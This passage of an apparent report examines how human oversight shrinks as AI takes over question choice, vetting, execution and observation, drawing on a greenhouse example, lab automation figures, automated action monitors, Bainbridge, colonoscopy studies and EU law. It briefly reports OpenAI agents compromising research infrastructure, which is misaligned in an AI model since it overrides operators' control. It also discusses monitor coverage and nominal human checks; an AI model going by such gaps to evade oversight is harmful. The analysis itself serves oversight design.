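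*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between developers who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM forbids humans to review code in its instructions to its agents. Most companies will probably end up somewhere in between. Reviewers could keep up while people wrote the code, so the question arose only because software had already taken over the writing and testing.

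### What people keep longest

AI laboratories have strong reasons to automate their own work, but they still leave the choice of direction to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

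OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code. By August, the agents also gave far more technical help and monitored experiments more, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. That share understates any influence the agents have on planning, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and an agent can write 10,000 lines of code to test an idea but only one line recommending that everyone abandon it.

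OpenAI's researchers also kept directing the work after they had set a task. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Meanwhile, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, which leaves researchers less time per agent than when there were few agents.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked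 fully autonomously, which would include identifying the problem.

So a person still chooses the question, even in the 26 per cent, but software does almost all of the step approval at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. The monitor's catch rate in this work is unknown. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human.

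All these figures come from the companies they describe, and both companies have reasons to impress investors with their progress and to reassure regulators about their control. METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it thought a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The index uses internal work records such as messages, which may be better evidence, but METR's criticism is a reason to wait for independent measurements.

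If people keep choosing the questions, it may not be because they are better at it. Anthropic compared the next steps its researchers took with the ones its models would have chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These were choices within projects that somebody had already selected, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can select the project, but it does suggest that people are better than models at a shrinking share of question choice.

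A simpler explanation is that automating the choice of a top-level question would save almost no time. A researcher who sets a task once and lets an agent work on it for hours spends very little of that time choosing the question. The calculation for the greenhouse gave a different result because the manager asks a new question in every cycle. Once a single question covers a hundred cycles, choosing it no longer slows the work down, and a company can leave the choice to people without losing speed.

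Companies can also take functions back. On 20 July, after OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service in which its models ran code during training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Later restrictions on its Astra model reduced that model's computing, but a shift to other models offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

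### Does the same order hold outside software?

In securities trading, prices arrive as numbers and orders leave as messages, so execution and observation are easy to script. Vetting disappears early because it causes delay, so people choose the strategy and its limits in advance. One commenter on Armstrong's essay preferred to call a high-frequency trading system a tool that people trust to run unattended, since it follows fairly simple instructions. It still counts as an agent in this report because its next trade depends on the results of the last.

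Insulin treatment was automated in a similar order. Pumps took over delivering doses while people with diabetes still pricked their fingers to measure their blood sugar. Wearable sensors later took over much of the measuring. In newer systems, a program uses the sensor's readings to adjust the pump every few minutes, day and night. Feedback and automatic approval arrived more or less together, because a system that had to wait for approval would be of little use while the patient slept. Patients and doctors still set the targets, and many patients still tell the system when they are about to eat.

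Physical execution need not be automated late, as pumps show. Delivering insulin and opening a valve are each one small, repeated movement that a cheap motor can make. Handling objects in a laboratory is much more varied. Among nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic examined for its study of autonomy, one group involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals. On scales from 1 to 10, a model rated this group 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. The low autonomy score means that the AI was mostly following explicit instructions. The model rated a group of cryptocurrency trades 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

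The contrast is weak evidence that people keep closer control of dangerous physical work. Anthropic listed these groups because their ratings were extreme, and it couldn't tell whether the trades and the chemicals were real or part of a simulation. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

Anthropic expects the shift away from approval to be slower in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a lawyer may have to read every case that a brief cites. But the difficulty of checking doesn't guarantee that people will keep doing it. High-frequency traders gave up vetting because trades happen too fast, and a law firm with ten times as many briefs as it can read would face the same choice as the software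 company with too many pull requests.

Execution can be the last function to be automated where physical work is varied and no cheap machine can do it. In the AI-run shop and café described earlier, software took over much of the choosing before it could do physical work such as carrying crates. The same could happen in the greenhouse if motorised valves were too expensive. The AI would decide each morning what to ask, accept its own schedule, read the sensors and text the manager a list of valves to open.

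## What remains of the human role as functions are scripted

When software takes over one of the operator's functions, some work remains for a person. In the greenhouse example, if the owner buys motorised valves, the manager no longer opens them, but somebody still has to decide which valves the controller can operate and when to shut it off. Parasuraman and colleagues argued more generally that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The remaining work takes much less time than the original function, and it can protect the crop better than that function did or hardly at all.

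### The greenhouse manager after each step

With *execution* scripted, the hypothetical manager has credentials and a stop switch. Credentials are the passwords and account rights that determine what the controller can operate. She can remove valve nine from the controller's account while an electrician works beside it, and never add the fertiliser pump. Without access to the pump, the controller can't run it, however persuasive the AI's reasons are and however tired she is. The stop switch closes every valve at once, which limits harm already under way but can also cause harm. On a cool night the valves can stay shut until morning, but in a heatwave the seedlings may die, so she also needs a way to water by hand. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants, similarly distinguishes systems that are simple and cheap to shut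 down, which a machine can stop automatically, from an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something has to keep stable.

When *observation* is scripted, sensors report to the AI, which sends the operator a summary at noon. She can still move the sensors, decide what the summary must include, and inspect the beds herself. All twelve beds can be within their target range while the leaves turn yellow, and an AI that overlooked the leaves when it wrote the schedule will probably overlook them when it writes the summary. Visiting one bed a day in rotation would take her a few minutes. She would reach a problem in any bed within twelve days, and after about six on average.

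Once *vetting* is scripted, she still has to write the permission rules and their exceptions. For example, the controller may run any valve for up to 30 minutes and all of them for up to 180 minutes in total, which is how long the tank lasts. It must ask her about anything longer. The limit on the total stops any schedule that would need more water than the tank holds, even if each valve stays within its own limit. But 25 minutes of watering floods the bed by the door, and the rule allows it unless she adds an exception. She also has to decide what the controller does if she doesn't answer.

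Once *question choice* is scripted, the operator has a standing goal, such as keeping soil moisture between 40 and 60 per cent with as little water as possible. She can rewrite it whenever she likes, but nothing in her day prompts her to. When she wrote a question every morning, she had a regular chance to consider whether it was the right one. If the owner replaces the tomatoes with basil in March, the old goal stays in force until somebody remembers to change it. She could restore a regular review by making the goal expire every three months unless she renews it.

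### From cases to rules

After all four steps, the manager makes hardly any decisions about particular waterings. She still makes a few about access, limits and goals, usually long before the cases they apply to. When she sets the 30-minute limit in February, she can't know about an electrician who will come in July. But deciding early gives her time to think, consult other people and look at old records.

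A rule also concentrates mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager decides on 4,380 valve settings a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which makes about 44 mistakes scattered over the year. If she instead writes one rule for the year, with a 1 per cent chance that it gets every setting wrong, the expected number of mistakes is still about 44. But there is a 99 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 1 per cent chance that all 4,380 settings are wrong, unless somebody notices. Observation therefore becomes more valuable once rules replace individual decisions, because a person who looks at the beds on the second day can correct a wrong rule before it does most of its damage.

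The wording of an approval rule determines how much of the decision the person makes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose user can specify in advance which actions need approval, such as any that involve a login screen. The paper leaves open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. If the manager writes "ask me before doing anything important", the AI decides what is important, so it does most of the vetting. "Ask me before any run longer than 30 minutes" leaves it much less to interpret.

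People also write rules for reasons mostly unrelated to risk, as Claude Code's users presumably did when they approved almost anything in advance.

### The test for a nominal role

A person's role is nominal if an automatic "yes" could replace her. To test this, somebody goes through the records and compares what the AI proposed with what she decided. The automatic "yes" would have given the same result every time she agreed. For proposals she changed or refused, the tester has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult because nobody observed the harm she prevented, such as a flood. A refusal may also have only delayed a proposal, as when she rejects a schedule and accepts the AI's reworded version of it the next day.

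A manager's contribution to safety depends on how many harmful schedules she changes. Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 watering schedules, 10 of them harmful. One changes 50 harmless schedules because she prefers to water at seven instead of six. The other changes only 5 schedules, all of them harmful.

| Invented manager | Share of all cases changed | Share of harmful cases changed | Harmful schedules carried out |
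|---|---|---|---|
| Fussy | 5% | 0% | 10 |
| Sparing | 0.5% | 50% | 5 |
| Automatic "yes" | 0% | 0% | 10 |

The fussy manager intervenes ten times as often as the sparing one. Her role isn't strictly nominal, since she does change the watering times, but it provides almost no protection against harm. Replacing the sparing manager, by contrast, would double the number of harmful schedules carried out.

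The records can also make a useful person look unnecessary. A contractor who drafts schedules may take more care because he knows that the manager reads them, and his work might get worse if an automatic "yes" openly replaced her. If she never touches the stop switch all year, an automatic "carry on" would have produced the same results, but she might still have stopped a flood if one had started. Her employer could test this in a drill by sending her a false flood reading and timing her response.

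Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that resembles this test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it more help in each round, starting with simple approvals and rejections, until it passes. The result measures how much human involvement the agent needs to finish its work, but it would measure how much is needed to protect other people only if the evaluators also counted harm. Otherwise, an agent that completed every task alone but leaked a confidential file could still get the highest autonomy rating.

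### Scales of autonomy

Writers often summarise what is left of the human role as a single level of autonomy. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation* gives a revised version with eight. At its fifth level, the computer chooses an action and performs it if a human approves. At the sixth, it performs the action unless a human objects. The results differ greatly when nobody is paying attention. If the hypothetical manager oversleeps, a harmful schedule waits on her phone for approval at the fifth level, but at the sixth the computer runs it and floods the beds.

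Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, because this implies that more of one means less of the other. He also quotes Sheridan, who in 2000 expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken his levels of automation.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of AI autonomy by the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the AI for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the AI and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives advice on request while the AI leads. The AI contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or before it takes a consequential action. An *observer* can only read a log of the AI's activity and switch it off. Feng and colleagues use "operator" only for the most active role, although an observer may also be the only person overseeing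 an AI. They argue that developers can choose the level independently of the AI's capability, for example by requiring even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

Two systems at the same level can differ in important ways. In both of the invented greenhouses below, the manager approves each day's schedule and motors carry it out, so both are at the fifth level of the revised scale.

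| Function | North greenhouse | South greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Question choice | The manager asks a new question each morning | The AI follows a standing goal |
| Vetting | The manager approves each schedule | The manager approves each schedule |
| Execution | Motors | Motors |
| Observation and feedback | The manager walks the rows and reports what she sees | Sensors report to the AI, which writes a summary |

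The south greenhouse is much more likely to over-water its beds for weeks while the meter readings improve, because nobody looks at the plants. A separate rating for each function, as in the four-stage model by Parasuraman and colleagues, would show this. PetroWiki adds that the levels of automation can change during use, so the south greenhouse's manager could take back observation during a heatwave.

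Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, also start by rating separately the authority to perform a task, to divide it into smaller ones, to start new tasks, and to change how the people and AI systems work together. They then combine these ratings into five levels. The four authorities can be present or absent in 16 combinations, but the levels cover only four of these, because the two lowest levels both include none of the authorities. The scale has no level for an AI that may start an investigation of bed four by itself but may not touch a valve. Hasan and colleagues call their work a vision and illustrate it with one software tool, so it remains unknown whether their levels predict anything about risk.

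Ratings for each function still don't show what the system is able to do. If the south greenhouse's controller could also spray pesticide, its ratings would stay the same, but its worst possible mistake would be far more serious. Feng and colleagues address this by separating autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator is highly autonomous but has little agency.

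Systems at different levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's approval first. They argue that the risks are similar if a simple approval is enough. The two agents are at different levels because of a human check that may be nominal.

### The hardest cases

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. According to Bainbridge, this leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. The central irony in her paper is that the designer may regard people as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still relies on them at the most difficult moments.

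Operators also lose the skill that those moments require. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may be a beginner again when she has to take over. She may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from her own clumsy correction. She is probably taking over because something unusual has happened, so she needs more skill than when she ran the plant every day.

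The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator summoned by an alarm has to act before she can do that.

Watching the machine doesn't prepare her well. Bainbridge cites research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm has to monitor the display instead, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making people keep a log is a traditional remedy, but they can write down numbers without taking them in. The greenhouse manager could type in twelve moisture readings the same way.

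If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its human supervisor can't vet those decisions by making them again. The supervisor can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. That description is probably too strong for answers that are easier to check than to produce, such as the location of a missing aircraft. It applies better to a watering schedule based on hundreds of sensor readings.

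Automatic control can also hide a fault until it is serious. In the invented greenhouse, the AI can make up for dirt in the valve at bed four by watering for longer. If the dirt builds up gradually, the plants look healthy and every summary is accurate until the flow falls to two-thirds of normal, when the bed needs 30 minutes of watering instead of 20. The manager set 30 minutes as the limit, so any further blockage leaves the bed short of water. If she hears about it only when the plants wilt, she has to deal with weeks of dirt at once. She would have had an earlier warning if she had asked to be told when a valve's running time rises by a fifth.

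Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have. The greenhouse manager knows to make an exception for the bed by the door because she has seen it flood. A successor who has only read summaries might delete the exception because it looks untidy.

Bainbridge recommends that operators practise at the real controls for a short time in each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she also recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they so rarely intervene. Some operators apparently practised without permission. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual.

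### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Bainbridge's argument about skill is persuasive but hard to test, as a recent attempt to measure AI's effect on doctors shows. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI.

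The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study's design can't establish that AI caused the drop, because nothing was randomised between the two periods and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. A different mix of patients or more hurried doctors could explain part of the drop. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,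 a review of the study, that it did not record how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent earlier without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. Either the Polish doctors became less effective even with the AI's help, or something other than the AI changed between the two periods.

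"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues respond to the concern that skills drift over time anyway by arguing that experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, such doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less focused and feel less responsible without it, which is mainly a problem of attention. The distinction affects the remedy, because practice restores a lost skill but may do little for someone who expects the machine to catch what she misses.

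*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, but a Norwegian trial has since looked for it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. For the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's final share differed significantly from its first.

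The trials don't contradict each other. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also had little data on some of the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Neither study lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's concern about people who never learned to work without the machine.

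### Law and blame

Courts have had to decide what counts as a human decision when someone relies heavily on a computer's output. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap in protection, because the lender often can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

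An employee's signature on the lender's refusal is therefore not enough to make the decision human. This resembles the test for a nominal role, but the Court considered how heavily lenders rely on scores, not how many bad scores they reject. It also gave no figure for how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that follows 95 per cent of scores and overrides the worst mistakes might still be drawing strongly on them.

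Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

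These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 mostly specifies what overseers must be able to do. Having a trained person with a working stop switch could formally satisfy much of it, even if that person never stopped anything harmful. The word "effectively" may let regulators demand evidence that oversight works, but the article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch harmful outputs.

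A person with little real control can still get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. Its light in the control room went out anyway, because the light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators thought the valve was shut, and they got much of the blame. She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to surprised pilots. Elish doesn't claim that these people made no mistakes, and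 two famous accidents aren't enough to tell how common misplaced blame is.

The greenhouse manager would be in this position if bed seven flooded after all four functions had been scripted. A contractor chose the valve controller, the owner chose the AI, and the noon summary showed nothing unusual, but she had the stop switch. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have known and changed. If she ignored three warnings, she deserves a good deal. If she received no warning and had no permission to change the limits, the switch made her responsible but gave her little control. The SCHUFA ruling shifts responsibility in the opposite direction, from the person who uses a score to the company that produces it.

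### Can fewer decisions be better oversight?

A person who makes fewer decisions may oversee a system better, because she has more time to think about each one. Vetting schedules used to take the hypothetical manager about 61 hours a year. If she spends 20 of those hours on a dozen rules, each rule gets 100 minutes, ten times as long as she spent on any schedule. She can spend the remaining 41 hours, almost seven minutes a day, looking at the plants.

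Shneiderman's framework supports this reply, since he treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and looks for designs with a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, can give a surgeon finer control over an incision. He also describes interlocks, which block an action unless a condition is met. On some jet aircraft, pilots can't engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Engineers chose that rule once, with plenty of time, and it works equally well on every landing, so few people would prefer to have a co-pilot approve reverse thrust each time.

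The interlock works because its designers could describe the danger in advance and measure it. It has no rule for dangers they didn't foresee, such as an electrician kneeling beside valve nine. Decisions made in advance can also be badly wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Shneiderman writes that its designers believed an automatic flight-control system could not fail, although it depended on a single sensor. The designers left the system out of the manual, and pilots had no training to override it. A few people had made the important decisions beforehand, and the pilots could not correct them in the air.

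Shneiderman argues from examples and doesn't compare rules with case-by-case approval. The greenhouse's owner could make that comparison by running the new rules on last year's schedules. The manager refused seven of the ten harmful ones that year. If the rules would have stopped eight without holding up many good schedules, they protect the crop better than her daily approval did, even though she now makes fewer decisions. If they would have stopped only four, she should go back to reading the schedule every morning.
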